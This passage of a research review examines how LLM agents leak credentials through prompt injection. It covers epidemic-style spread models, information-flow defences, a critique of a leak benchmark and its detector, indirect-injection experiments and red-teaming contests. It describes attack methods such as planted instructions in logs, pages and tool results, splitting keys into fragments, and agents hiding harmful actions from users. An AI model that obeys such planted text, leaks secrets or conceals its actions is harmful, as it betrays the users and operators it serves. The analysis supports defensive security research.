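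*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) derives the same total for agents that create other agents. It counts only the new agents that inherit authority, so R is the average number of agents that each agent creates times the probability that a new agent receives authority. A company could let its assistant create a dozen helpers and still keep R below 1 if each helper had less than a one-in-twelve chance of receiving credentials.

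These figures are averages, and an outbreak with R above 1 can still die out. With five contacts at 30%, the first agent infects nobody 17% of the time, and the outbreak dies out on its own about 32% of the time overall. *AgentWorm* (2026) states that any value above 1 "guarantees" a self-sustaining outbreak, but this is true only in a model based on averages, without chance.

The infection probability is the product of the probabilities of several steps. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies an attack that spreads through documents people exchange, without their assistants communicating directly. An assistant has to keep the instruction in its memory and later reproduce it in a new document, and another assistant has to read that document and keep the instruction too. If keeping, reproducing and reading each happen two-thirds of the time, the infection probability is about 30%, as in the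 first example. Halving any one of these rates lowers R from about 1.5 to about 0.74, so a defender needs to weaken only one step.

The number of contacts used to calculate R has to cover the whole time an agent stays infected. *AgentWorm* models infected agents that keep contacting peers until someone cleans them up. If an infected agent makes five contacts per cycle, each with a 10% chance of infection, this looks like the harmless R of 0.5. But if the chance of clean-up is 5% per cycle, the agent stays infected for 20 cycles on average. By *AgentWorm*'s formulas, R is then about 8, and the outbreak settles with 87% of agents infected. If the chance of clean-up is 50% per cycle, the outbreak dies out. An instruction stored in long-term memory is therefore much more dangerous than one that disappears with the conversation.

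Growth slows as more agents become infected, because more contacts reach agents that already carry the instruction. If a share x of agents is infected, the effective R is R × (1 − x), so an R of 1.5 falls to 1 once a third of the agents are infected. If each agent makes its contacts once and stops, new infections decline from then on. If infected agents stay infected and keep making contacts, the rate of new infections is proportional to x × (1 − x). This produces logistic growth, an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponential, is steepest when half the agents are infected, and then flattens. Lee and Tiwari report roughly this shape in simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents.

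*EVOMAL* (2026) applies a branching model to infected add-on skills and states that it treats the rates as constant and describes only the early phase. Agents that run the same LLM also violate the assumption that each contact adopts the instruction independently. If the 30% is the chance that the wording works on this LLM at all, either all five contacts adopt the instruction or none do. R is still 1.5, but 70% of outbreaks stop at the first agent and the rest reach every agent. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared failure causes and repeated contacts among the factors that shift the threshold, and concludes that R has to be estimated for each deployment and can't be taken from a single-step benchmark.

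### What the model never reads

If two runs of the assistant differ only in the database password, and the password never influences the context, the model receives the same text in both runs and produces each possible output with the same probability. Someone who sees only the output therefore can't tell which password was in use, however clever the injection. Computer scientists call this property noninterference.

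Under the rule in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), once an agent has read a secret, everything it derives from its context counts as secret too. The assistant's whole repair report would therefore be secret, even if it never mentions the password.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes agent software that keeps a tool's result out of the model's context by storing it in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. When the model uses the name in a later tool call, the software fills in the real value. An attacker's instruction can get the model to put a password's variable name in an email, and the email tool then sends the password even though the model never read it. When Costa and colleagues switched off the checks on tool calls, practical injection attacks worked against every design they tested, including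 their own. Noninterference therefore has to cover what the tools send as well as what the model writes.

"Influence" also includes faint traces such as an error message or a blocked action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents and proves a noninterference theorem for every program in it. Under the theorem, a secret can still affect whether a run finishes, which can reveal one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Work in this field commonly allows a leak of one bit per run. But the paper shows that if software outside the protected part restarts the run freely, an attacker can collect the whole secret bit by bit. A random 20-character password of letters and digits holds about 119 bits, so an attacker could extract it in as few as about 119 well-chosen runs.

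*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) deals with the same problem in an agent that may check true-or-false facts about hidden values. It limits how many times the agent can reuse a hidden value, in practice to five. Five yes-or-no answers improve the odds of guessing a secret by a factor of at most 32, which is negligible for a long random password but serious for a four-digit PIN.

Strict noninterference would rule out many useful agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that discloses private data by design, because it tells anyone who requests a meeting when its user is free. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing that an attacker couldn't also have learned from the reference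 agent. Extracting the calendar through an injection doesn't violate this definition, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed it too, but extracting a password-reset code does.

Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the times at which the model obeys injections are fixed in advance. In the order service, the assistant would lose its ability to send web requests before it opened the log. David C similarly recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Software that blocks every call also meets the standard, because the standard doesn't measure usefulness.

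Even if the password is hidden in a vault, a planted line can still get the assistant to query the customer table. *SPA* (2026) separates confidentiality, which keeps sensitive data away from unauthorised destinations, from integrity, which keeps untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted input. The vault protects the password's confidentiality, but stopping the query requires an integrity rule, such as refusing bulk exports in any run where the assistant has read the public log. The rule has to be fairly precise, because the repair may require both reading the log and querying the database.

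## A benchmark of thirteen attack categories at three pressure levels

In May 2026, Tapwal and colleagues supplied some of the measured rates that the formulas for compounding risk need. They gave 2,000 tasks to a chain of four agents that could reach 40 fake secrets. With no defence, at least one secret appeared in the chain's final output in 71.2% of the tasks. They report that their detector, PRISM, reduced this rate to zero.

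### The agents and the attacker

The four agents work in a fixed order, and each runs a different small open model. A Planner (Llama 3.1 8B) breaks the task into steps, a Researcher (Gemma 2 9B) looks things up, a Coder (Qwen 2.5 7B) writes code, and an Executor (Mistral 7B) carries out the work and writes the final answer. Each agent adds its output to a shared context, and nothing is removed from it, so the Executor reads everything the other three wrote.

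The benchmark simulates a payments company and gives the agents six tools to read files, search files, inspect settings, query a database, call outside services and run code. Each task targets between one and three secrets, but the agents leaked an average of 11.5 copies of secrets per undefended task, or about 16 counting only tasks with a leak, perhaps because they copied whole settings files.

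The attacker controls only the task prompt. The prompt_injection category therefore tests direct injection, and its leak rate is weak evidence of how often instructions planted in a log would cause leaks. In the inter_agent category, agents read one another's output, but none of them is hostile.

The final output counts as a leak if it contains an exact copy of a secret, no matter who will read it. The order-service assistant would therefore be counted as leaking the database password even if it quoted the password to the engineer who asked for the repair.

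### The thirteen categories

Tapwal and colleagues name their categories without defining them, so the descriptions in this table are inferred from the names. The last column gives the leak rate when the agents' prompts included a warning about handling secrets.

| Category | Likely content | Tasks | Leak rate, no defence | Leak rate, warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| debug_service | Find the fault in a failing service | 139 | 83.2% | 57.0% |
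| encoded_leak | Give out a secret in altered form | 151 | 82.8% | 49.1% |
| config_review | Check settings files | 166 | 80.5% | 45.3% |
| inter_agent | Work in which secrets pass between agents | 179 | 77.5% | 47.8% |
| chain_exploit | A series of steps that together expose a secret | 168 | 76.7% | 51.2% |
| incident_response | Help with an outage or break-in | 157 | 75.2% | 44.6% |
| deployment | Release or install software | 155 | 73.9% | 42.0% |
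| authority_impersonation | A sender claims a rank or role | 155 | 72.3% | 44.5% |
| social_engineering | A false story makes disclosure look proper | 155 | 70.6% | 41.2% |
| hypothetical | The request comes as a thought experiment | 134 | 67.0% | 36.9% |
| role_play | The agents play a character with other rules | 138 | 59.4% | 45.3% |
| prompt_injection | Instructions try to override the agents' own | 152 | 56.4% | 42.7% |
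| multi_vector | Several techniques at once | 151 | 46.6% | 38.8% |

With about 150 tasks in each category, chance could move a rate by six to eight points either way, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. Some entries also don't correspond to a whole number of tasks. For example, 115 of the 139 debug_service tasks would be 82.7% and 116 would be 83.5%, but the paper reports 83.2%. The column without a defence averages 71.2%, which matches the paper's overall figure, but the warning column averages 45% and the paper's overall figure is 49.3%.

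The encoded_leak figure may be too low, since the scoring looks only for exact copies.

### Why routine requests leaked more

Agents leaked credentials in 78% of tasks in the four categories that look like ordinary technical work (debug_service, config_review, incident_response and deployment). The rate was 57% in the four categories where the attempt to manipulate the model is most obvious (prompt_injection, role_play, hypothetical and multi_vector), a difference too large to be chance.

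Part of the reason may be that routine work exposes the agents to secrets. An agent has to open a settings file to review it, whereas an agent told to ignore its instructions may never call a tool. Debugging also tends to print secrets where the model can read them, as it did in the skills Chen and colleagues studied. Tapwal and colleagues don't report how often the agents fetched a secret in each category, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap this explains.

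The other likely reason is that overt attacks make a model more cautious. Rahman and Kim (2026) tested this more directly in *The Framing Gap*, on six models that included the same four. Their agent already had a secret in its context and had to summarise a web page that contained a request for it, so differences in fetching can't explain the results. Overtly worded requests extracted the secret from the four small models in 10% to 26% of trials. When the page presented the same leak as routine data handling, the rate rose to 62.5% for Llama and Qwen and 86.2% for Gemma. Mistral's rate hardly changed, from 26% to 27.5%.

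Rahman and Kim also tested variations of a page that had made GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, leak the secret every time. When the page called the secret a credential, the model leaked it in none of 20 trials. The word seems to have made the model cautious in a way that its instructions to keep the value confidential had not. These were indirect injections with a single decision each, so they are only loosely comparable to a four-agent chain.

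The warning column in the table fits the same explanation. The warning cut leaks by 26 to 35 points in the four routine categories, but by only 8 to 14 points in multi_vector, prompt_injection and role_play. If an obvious attack already makes a model less likely to leak, a warning has less to add. The hypothetical category doesn't fit this pattern, since the warning cut its leaks by 30 points.

It may also explain why the multi_vector category leaked least. An attacker who combines several techniques gives the model several chances to notice one of them. Role-play was less effective here than a plain request to debug something, although *AgentCrypt* (2025) describes language models as "highly susceptible" to it.

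Authority_impersonation and social_engineering fall between the two groups, at 72.3% and 70.6%. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how a false claim of authority can work without disrupting the task. The attacker writes that an audit or eligibility check requires the protected value, and the agent fills it in while completing its job. Such an attack looks more like office work than an attempt to override anything. Encoded_leak is the clear exception to the pattern, because it had the second-highest rate even though asking for a secret in disguised form is hardly routine.

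Larger models may not behave the same way. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes gave three large models 12 ordinary tasks with no attacker. The models generally handled obvious passwords and keys well. But one task was to move build settings with embedded keys and tokens from a private repository to a public one. Only 0% to 10% of runs on that task met every safety criterion, even though two of the three models did the migration itself perfectly. A run could fail on a single criterion, so this isn't a credential leak rate, but it suggests that routine work is a hazard for large models too.

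Small models do not necessarily set an upper limit either, because a weak agent may fail to find the password at all. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) compared ten agents and found that those that completed more tasks also tended to collect more data they did not need. The rate of unneeded collection was 6.8% for a Llama model with three billion parameters and 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.

### What raising the pressure did

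The benchmark has 700 tasks at low pressure, 660 at medium and 640 at high. When describing the attacker, Tapwal and colleagues define pressure as the strength of cues such as urgency, authority or explicit requests for sensitive information. But when describing how they built the benchmark, they define it as how openly a prompt shows its intent. Low-pressure prompts are "benign queries with minimal adversarial intent", medium-pressure prompts are partly adversarial, and high-pressure prompts are explicit attempts to extract credentials.

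The definitions can assign different pressure levels to the same message. A frantic message from a supposed director who asks only for a settings file would rank high on cues and low on openness. The openness definition also fits some of the categories poorly, since it is hard to picture a benign authority impersonation.

| Leak rate | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.4% | 70.1% | 73.5% |
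| Warning prompt | 52.2% | 53.4% | 41.2% |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | 14.7% | 16.3% | 28.3% |
| Span tagger | 15.9% | 16.7% | 11.9% |

Without a defence, pressure made almost no difference. The three-point rise from low to high pressure could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about eight points. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pipeline causes the leaks, not the pressure.

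That may be right, but the flat leak rate has other possible explanations when agents already leak credentials in response to 70% of benign requests. The remaining 30% may be tasks in which the agents never opened the right file or lost track of what they were doing, and a more urgent prompt wouldn't change that. An explicit request for a password also shows the agents where to look but alerts them that something is wrong, and these two effects may cancel out. The levels aren't perfectly matched either. According to the paper, each task comes in all three versions, but the three counts differ.

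The results with the warning prompt give some support to the idea of cancelling effects. The prompt reduced leaks by 18 points at low pressure, 17 at medium and 32 at high. An agent told to protect credentials can easily apply that instruction to someone who demands a credential, but less easily to someone who wants a service fixed. The benchmark doesn't record whether the agents still completed their tasks. When Ahmed and colleagues had users word their requests cautiously, leaks fell, but in most cases the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell.

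The classifier and the span tagger are trained detectors that check finished text for secrets. The classifier combines many small decision trees, while the tagger labels the text piece by piece. As pressure rose from low to high, the share of leaks prevented fell from 79% to 61% for the classifier but rose from 77% to 84% for the tagger. Both should have got worse if high pressure only made secrets harder to spot. The paper has no firm explanation, but suggests that the tagger is sensitive to formatting that changes with the pressure level.

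### Where the secrets entered

A smaller analysis follows secrets through the pipeline in a sample that its percentages imply was 26 tasks. The Researcher was the first to fetch a secret in 14 tasks and the Coder in six, while the Planner and Executor were never first. The paper doesn't account for the other six tasks. The Researcher and Coder were also the first to write a secret in their output in 14 and six tasks, which suggests that the agent that fetched a secret usually passed it straight on. Across the sample, messages carried 169 copies of secrets to the Coder and 289 to the Executor.

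Of the 78 messages between agents, 43.6% contained at least one secret. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 33% to 55%, and the uncertainty is even greater because messages from the same task aren't independent. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, 2026) covers internal messages on a much larger scale, with 1,000 scenarios and five production models.

Tapwal and colleagues take the 43.6% as confirmation that secrets leak mainly by propagation. The Executor writes the final answer and was never the first to fetch a secret, so in this sample the secrets had to reach it from another agent. But a single agent doing the whole job might have leaked just as often. Settling that would require leak rates for shorter pipelines, which are missing.

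### How PRISM works

PRISM monitors each agent while it writes. For every token it calculates 16 features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines them into a risk score:

risk = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆ + b)

Each f is a feature, each w is its learned weight, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. PRISM lets the token through if the result is below 0.30, replaces it with a placeholder from 0.30 up to 0.60, and stops the agent's output at 0.60 or above. A separate audit then compares coded fragments of the finished text with fragments of the registered secrets.

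The main idea concerns entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is about its next token. On PRISM's scale it is

H = −Σ p log p / log V

where p is the probability of each possible token and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when every token is equally likely. A model writing an ordinary sentence often has several reasonable next words, but a model copying a random key has only one correct continuation at each step. Tapwal and colleagues prove that a model which gives the correct token a high probability must have low entropy. If that probability is at least 80%, H can't exceed about 0.25, and they describe PRISM as stepping in when entropy falls below that line.

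The feature with the heaviest weight, 0.883, is whether text matches the format of an identifier. A measure of how far probability is concentrated on a few tokens has a weight of 0.778, and low entropy has a weight of 0.554. Seven features, including two based on the model's internal activity, have a weight of zero. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a detector that instead reads the model's internal activity after both the secret and the request have entered the context, and tries to flag access to the secret before the model writes anything.

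The researchers trained PRISM on 195 tasks from a simulated healthcare company, then ran it on the payments company without adjusting it. They compared it with eight other defences. The last column of the table shows how much each defence reduced the leak rate, as a share of the rate with no defence.

| Method | How it works | Leak rate | Reported recall | Leaks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 71.2% | | |
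| Presidio | Looks for names, personal data and similar strings | 65.8% | 0.054 | 8% |
| TruffleHog | Looks for known key formats and random-looking text | 64.2% | 0.070 | 10% |
| Basic guardrail | Applies a fixed list of patterns | 63.1% | 0.081 | 11% |
| LLM judge | A second language model reviews the output | 63.1% | 0.081 | 11% |
| Warning prompt | Instructs the agents beforehand | 49.3% | 0.280 | 31% |
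| detect-secrets | Looks for random-looking text | 43.3% | 0.279 | 39% |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | Trained on features of the text | 19.2% | 0.520 | 73% |
| Span tagger | Trained to label secrets piece by piece | 15.0% | 0.562 | 79% |
| PRISM | Monitors each token during writing | 0.0% | 0.712 | 100% |

### Figures that are hard to reconcile

Several of these results are hard to reconcile. Definitions that the paper leaves out could explain some of the tensions, and none of the tensions proves that the 0% is wrong.

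Recall is normally the share of real leaks that a detector catches, so PRISM's would be 1, since it let nothing through. Its reported recall is instead 0.712, which equals the undefended leak rate of 71.2%. In eight of the nine defended rows, recall equals 71.2% minus the method's own leak rate. That would be the share of all 2,000 tasks in which the method prevented a leak, not the share of the 1,424 tasks that leaked without it. If this is a slip, it makes every method look worse than it was.

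Tapwal and colleagues offer two other explanations in different parts of the paper. One is that recall counts suspicious passages, not complete secrets. The other is that the monitor fired on 71.2% of the leaking tasks before the final audit ran. But they also report that the audit caught nothing extra, in which case about 410 tasks should have leaked.

The number of interventions is also puzzling. PRISM scored 1,359 tasks at or above the halt threshold, but the paper counts only 214 tasks (10.7%) as modified. To stop 1,424 leaks, a defence has to change something in 1,424 tasks. Perhaps PRISM often stopped an earlier agent, so the Executor's answer no longer contained a secret and passed unmodified. If so, the reported "utility" of 89.3%, which is the share of outputs that passed unmodified, doesn't show whether those answers were useful. The span tagger's row has the same problem, with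 a large fall in leaks but only 0.4% of outputs modified.

The paper's claim that PRISM altered no clean output conflicts with its other results. About 177 clean tasks (30.8%) scored between 0.65 and 0.75, above the 0.60 threshold at which PRISM is meant to halt. According to the paper, PRISM sanitised these outputs without fully halting them, but sanitising an output alters it. In a separate test on 200 of the tasks, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 0.864, which is consistent with 19 correct alarms and three false ones. False alarms matter here because if PRISM stops an agent halfway through a legitimate repair, the effect is the same as if the agent had refused it.

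Low entropy is a weak sign of a leak. The theorem shows that faithful copying produces low entropy, but many other things produce it too. In the paper's own training data, clean outputs had an average entropy of 0.183, higher than the 0.094 for leaking ones but still below the supposed trigger of about 0.25. Harmless copying also looks much the same as copying a key. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, and found that the models gave most of the tokens they copied correctly a much higher probability than any alternative.

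Ordinary writing can score just as low. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured more than a million tokens of a model's mathematical reasoning, and 80% of them would fall below roughly 0.06 on PRISM's scale. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), the average for ordinary generated code was between 0.058 and 0.160, depending on the model and the programming language.

PRISM may therefore depend more on what the text looks like than on entropy. It missed 1.4% of leaks in a small test when it used only features visible in the text, and at least 5.3% without the features that recognise credential formats. Removing the entropy feature eliminated one false alarm. Tapwal and colleagues warn that these tests used different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

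The stage analysis raises a related doubt. In 18 of 25 interventions, PRISM first fired at the Planner, before any agent had fetched a secret, so copying can't have triggered it. The paper's explanation is that the Planner's output already indicated "high-risk intent". PRISM may be recognising hostile tasks, or merely tasks that involve credentials. That would work very well on this benchmark, but it could also block an engineer who needs an old database password replaced.

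Two smaller results also look odd. The LLM judge and the basic guardrail have identical leak rates overall and at every pressure level, which is unlikely if one is a language model and the other a fixed list of patterns. The paper also reports 95.7% accuracy on 59 held-out training tasks with a single error, but one error in 59 would give 98.3%. An accuracy of 95.7% would fit one error in 23 tasks.

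Finally, Tapwal and colleagues tested secrets in different formats, which defeated most of the pattern scanners at least some of the time. TruffleHog, for example, went from detecting 67.6% of secrets to under 10% for most of the changes, while PRISM never fell below 95.9%. However, PRISM's average risk score stayed between 0.749 and 0.751. This would be expected if the researchers reformatted text that the models had already written, since the probabilities from the original writing would stay the same. A real attacker would ask the model to reformat the secret as it writes, which could change those probabilities. The paper lists attackers who encode or split up secrets among the threats it did not evaluate.

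## Experiments with instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In the benchmark by Tapwal and colleagues, the attacker typed straight into the agents' prompt. An attacker who uses indirect injection never talks to the agent, so more has to go right before a secret gets out. (The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, calls this kind of attack agent hijacking.)

### Five steps from a planted line to a stolen password

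1. **Placement.** The attacker puts text where the agent may read it. In the order-service example this is a request that ends up in the log. It could also be a product review, an email, a comment in code or the description of a web page.
2. **Retrieval.** The agent, or the software around it, loads the text into the context.
3. **Adoption.** The model treats the text as an instruction, which it can do because nothing in its architecture marks the text as mere data.
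4. **Access.** The secret is already in the context, or the agent fetches it.
5. **Exit.** The agent sends the secret through an exit channel that the attacker can read.

Once the text is in place, the chance of a theft is the product of the chances of the remaining steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. If the assistant opens the poisoned log in half of its repairs, adopts the instruction in 10% of those cases, has access to the password in 80% of those, and then sends it half the time, the overall chance is 2%. An experiment that starts with the log open and the password in the context would measure a 5% chance for the same assistant. Most experiments do fix some of the steps in advance, and many leave out access to a secret because their attackers want something else.

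*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea of indirect injection to Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that web pages and documents could redirect applications that read them. Later benchmarks include InjecAgent, which has 1,054 test cases and gives each a single verdict. AgentDojo, from 2024, has 97 ordinary office, messaging, banking and travel tasks and 629 security tests, each pairing a task with an attacker's goal. It also checks whether the agent still finishes the user's work.

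AgentDojo includes attempts to steal data, but Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* that the data in those tests, such as a security code in an email, comes from the outside source that the attacker controls. The tests therefore don't show whether an agent would reveal a password it had come across earlier in its work.

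### Following a planted string

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) investigated the step at which injections fail. Each planted instruction told the agent to send a report to the attacker's address and contained a unique fake secret. Software searched every tool call for this secret and recorded whether it reached the agent's context, a shared memory, a second agent and finally an outgoing message.

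The attacker's own text contained the fake secret, so an agent that sent it out had obeyed the attacker but had not revealed anything the attacker didn't already know. The study therefore measures whether an attacker can steer an agent, but not whether the agent can be made to access a real secret. This table gives the number of undefended runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Where the instruction was | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat v3 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
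|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record already in the agent's memory | 12 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A result from a tool | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A web page that one agent summarised for another | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Text that first asked for extra privileges | 0 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 1 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Every model read the planted text in every attacked run, so the differences arose at later steps. (The paper puts the number of attacked runs at 764, but 256 of those were clean controls with nothing planted in them.)

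DeepSeek's results are the most useful for anyone planning a test. The model never obeyed an instruction from its memory and always obeyed one from a tool, so a company that checked only one of the two would have misjudged it. Wang suggests that the model trusts stored records less than live results, but has no direct evidence for this. The samples are also weaker evidence than they look, because Wang ran the models at temperature zero, which makes a model give nearly the same output each time. Eight successes out of eight may therefore be closer to one success repeated eight times.

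In the test with a summary, the fake secret reached the shared memory in all 16 runs with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, in three of 20 with GPT-5-mini, and in none of 40 with the two Claude models. Wang takes this as a sign that Claude's defence acts when the model writes the summary. That's possible, but any decent summary of a web page would leave out a random string. A model could also paraphrase an instruction in its summary and omit the string, and the scoring would miss it.

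GPT-4o-mini usually followed the hidden instruction in the step after it read it, while DeepSeek sometimes finished the whole legitimate task first and followed the instruction up to 12 steps later. In the memory test, a compromised agent sent the proper report to the user's supervisor and then another to the attacker, so a user who only checked that the supervisor's report had arrived would not have noticed the second one.

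### An API key within reach

Lan and colleagues put a fake API key in the context of a small agent, which ran the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and had a user ask it to summarise a web page. The attacker's instruction was in the page's title, description, body or link text, all of which the software loaded automatically. Many assistants fetch a preview of a page as soon as somebody mentions a link to it, so an instruction can enter the context even if nobody asked the assistant to read the page.

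The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. When the instruction asked for the key in one piece, the agent's first request contained at least part of the key in 97% of runs. The instruction's position on the page mattered little. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked normal, so checking only that answer would have missed nearly all of them.

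In half the runs, the instruction asked for the key in several pieces. Of these runs, 77% reached the attacker's server, and only 26% had any part of the key in the first request. Lan and colleagues treat the lower figure as a gain in stealth, but their definition of a leak includes fragments, so the drop may mean that the small model often sent the wrong thing.

These credential extraction rates are very high, but the setup favoured the attacker. The poisoned page and the key were both in the context from the start, and the agent's standing instructions covered only the format of its tool calls. Rahman and Kim instructed their agents to keep the secret confidential, and extracted it from the same Qwen model less often.

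Lan and colleagues argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they use tools and follow instructions, including an attacker's, more reliably. This reasoning holds only if developers don't also train their larger models to resist such attacks, and tests of those models give it little support.

### Passwords and less guarded data

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether models protect passwords better than other personal data. They ran a simulated banking agent on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4, and gave it 16 user tasks. They planted a message with instructions to email some of the customer's details to an outsider. The requested details were the password alone, the password with one or two other items, or other items without the password.

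Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed the details in 93% of tests when the message did not ask for the password. When the message asked only for the password, Claude and four of the other five models never sent it, but Llama 4 did.

For the mixed requests, the paper's main success rate is misleading because it counts an attack as successful if any of the requested data gets out, even if the agent emails the customer's address but withholds the password. Alizadeh and colleagues also counted password leaks alone. When the request included one other item besides the password, two models leaked the password, GPT-3.5 in three of 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama 4 in two (12.5%). When it included two other items, all but two of the models leaked the password at least once.

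Passwords leaked much less than other data. The paper also concludes that asking for other items alongside a password makes it more likely to leak, which is plausible but based on only a few runs. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, leaking passwords when they were requested with one other item but not with two. The models' general caution about passwords is consistent with Rahman and Kim's finding that GPT-4o stopped leaking a secret once the page labelled it a credential.

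A much larger experiment shows a similar gap between steering an agent and getting private data out of it. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Nanyang Technological University, IBM Research and other institutions, tested two web-browsing agents on a simulated shopping site. Each agent ran on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team ran each of the 264 attack cases in the StakeBench benchmark three times on all four combinations of agent and model. Direct attacks succeeded 79% to 92% of the time and indirect ones 42% to 68%.

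The direct figure comes from cases where the attacker's text was in the agent's main input, where the user's request would be, so the agent was largely doing what its apparent user wanted. Most of the attackers' goals were shopping harms, such as buying a different product, cancelling an order or placing it three times, so neither range measures how often agents leak credentials.

Only two of the 13 templates for hidden text were designed to expose the user's private information, for example by getting the agent to post it in a public review. The table compares them with the two templates designed to change what the agent bought, and also includes the most striking result from Alizadeh and colleagues. Each StakeBench rate combines both agents and is based on 144 runs.

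| Experiment and model | Easier goal | Guarded data |
|---|---|---|
| StakeBench, GPT-5 | 90% (made the purchase the attacker wanted) | 0.7% (exposed private information) |
| StakeBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% (same goal) | 34% (same goal) |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% (emailed other personal details) | 0% (emailed the password when the message asked for nothing else) |

GPT-5 was easier to steer into a purchase than Gemini but almost never exposed private information. Someone who relied on the purchase results to choose a model for handling credentials could therefore choose the wrong one.

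The gap is probably smaller than it looks, for several reasons. Posting personal details on a review page takes several steps, so an agent can fail because it makes a mistake as well as because it is cautious. In the GPT-5 runs that targeted private information, the attack disrupted the user's task between 14% and 64% of the time, depending on the agent and the template. The shopping users had also given their agents some freedom to follow the reviews. When Wang and colleagues edited one template to remove the permission to complete purchases, its success rate fell from 78% to 66%.

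The similarity between the attacker's goal and the user's task mattered more. If the attacker promoted a product in the category the user was shopping for, the attack succeeded 71% to 79% of the time, depending on the agent. For a product in another category the rate was about 30%, and for a goal other than a purchase it was 6% with one agent and 28% with the other. Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of 48 banking tasks, where injections succeeded more often in tasks that involved looking up account or login details than in payments. Stealing a password is much closer to repairing an order service, where reading the settings file is part of the job, than to buying shoes.

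StakeBench also shows that some attacks failed only because the agent got lost before it reached the planted text. With one agent, attacks on purchases succeeded 79% of the time when the agent started from the shop's home page and 97% when it started at the injected instruction. A more competent agent would get lost less often, so attacks could succeed more often against it even if it were no more likely to follow the injected instructions it read.

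### Competitions with human attackers

All the attacks described so far followed templates researchers had written in advance, but human attackers can change an attack when it fails. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded.

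For breaches of confidentiality, the category closest to credential theft, indirect attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time and direct ones 7.8%. In StakeBench, direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones, probably because "direct" meant something different there. A direct attacker in StakeBench replaced or added to a shopper's request, while one in the contest was a user asking for something forbidden, which developers train models to refuse. Confidentiality breaches also include more than credential theft. The Decoder shows an example in which an agent hands over another patient's medical record.

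A later contest, reported in Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, dealt only with indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. To succeed, an attacker generally had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about an urgent deadline as read. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

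These rates count only attacks that both steered the agent into a harmful action and concealed it from the user. A thief may not need the concealment, since a stolen key still works after the user notices the theft. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final answer concealed about 53% of the harmful actions it took, compared with 24% for Opus 4.5. Dividing the rates by these shares gives the rate of harmful actions, concealed or not, which is about 16% for Gemini and about 2% for Opus. Opus still did far better, but the gap between the two falls from a factor of 17 to a factor of eight.

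Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, because the attackers had unusual advantages. They could read the whole conversation before writing the planted text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But the average success rate also includes attempts by beginners and half-formed experiments. Of the attacks that participants thought good enough to submit, 12.8% succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts. A skilled attacker could probably beat the average rate even with less information.

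Some of the attacks also worked on other models. The researchers took 44 attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack by trial and error on a different model from the victim's.

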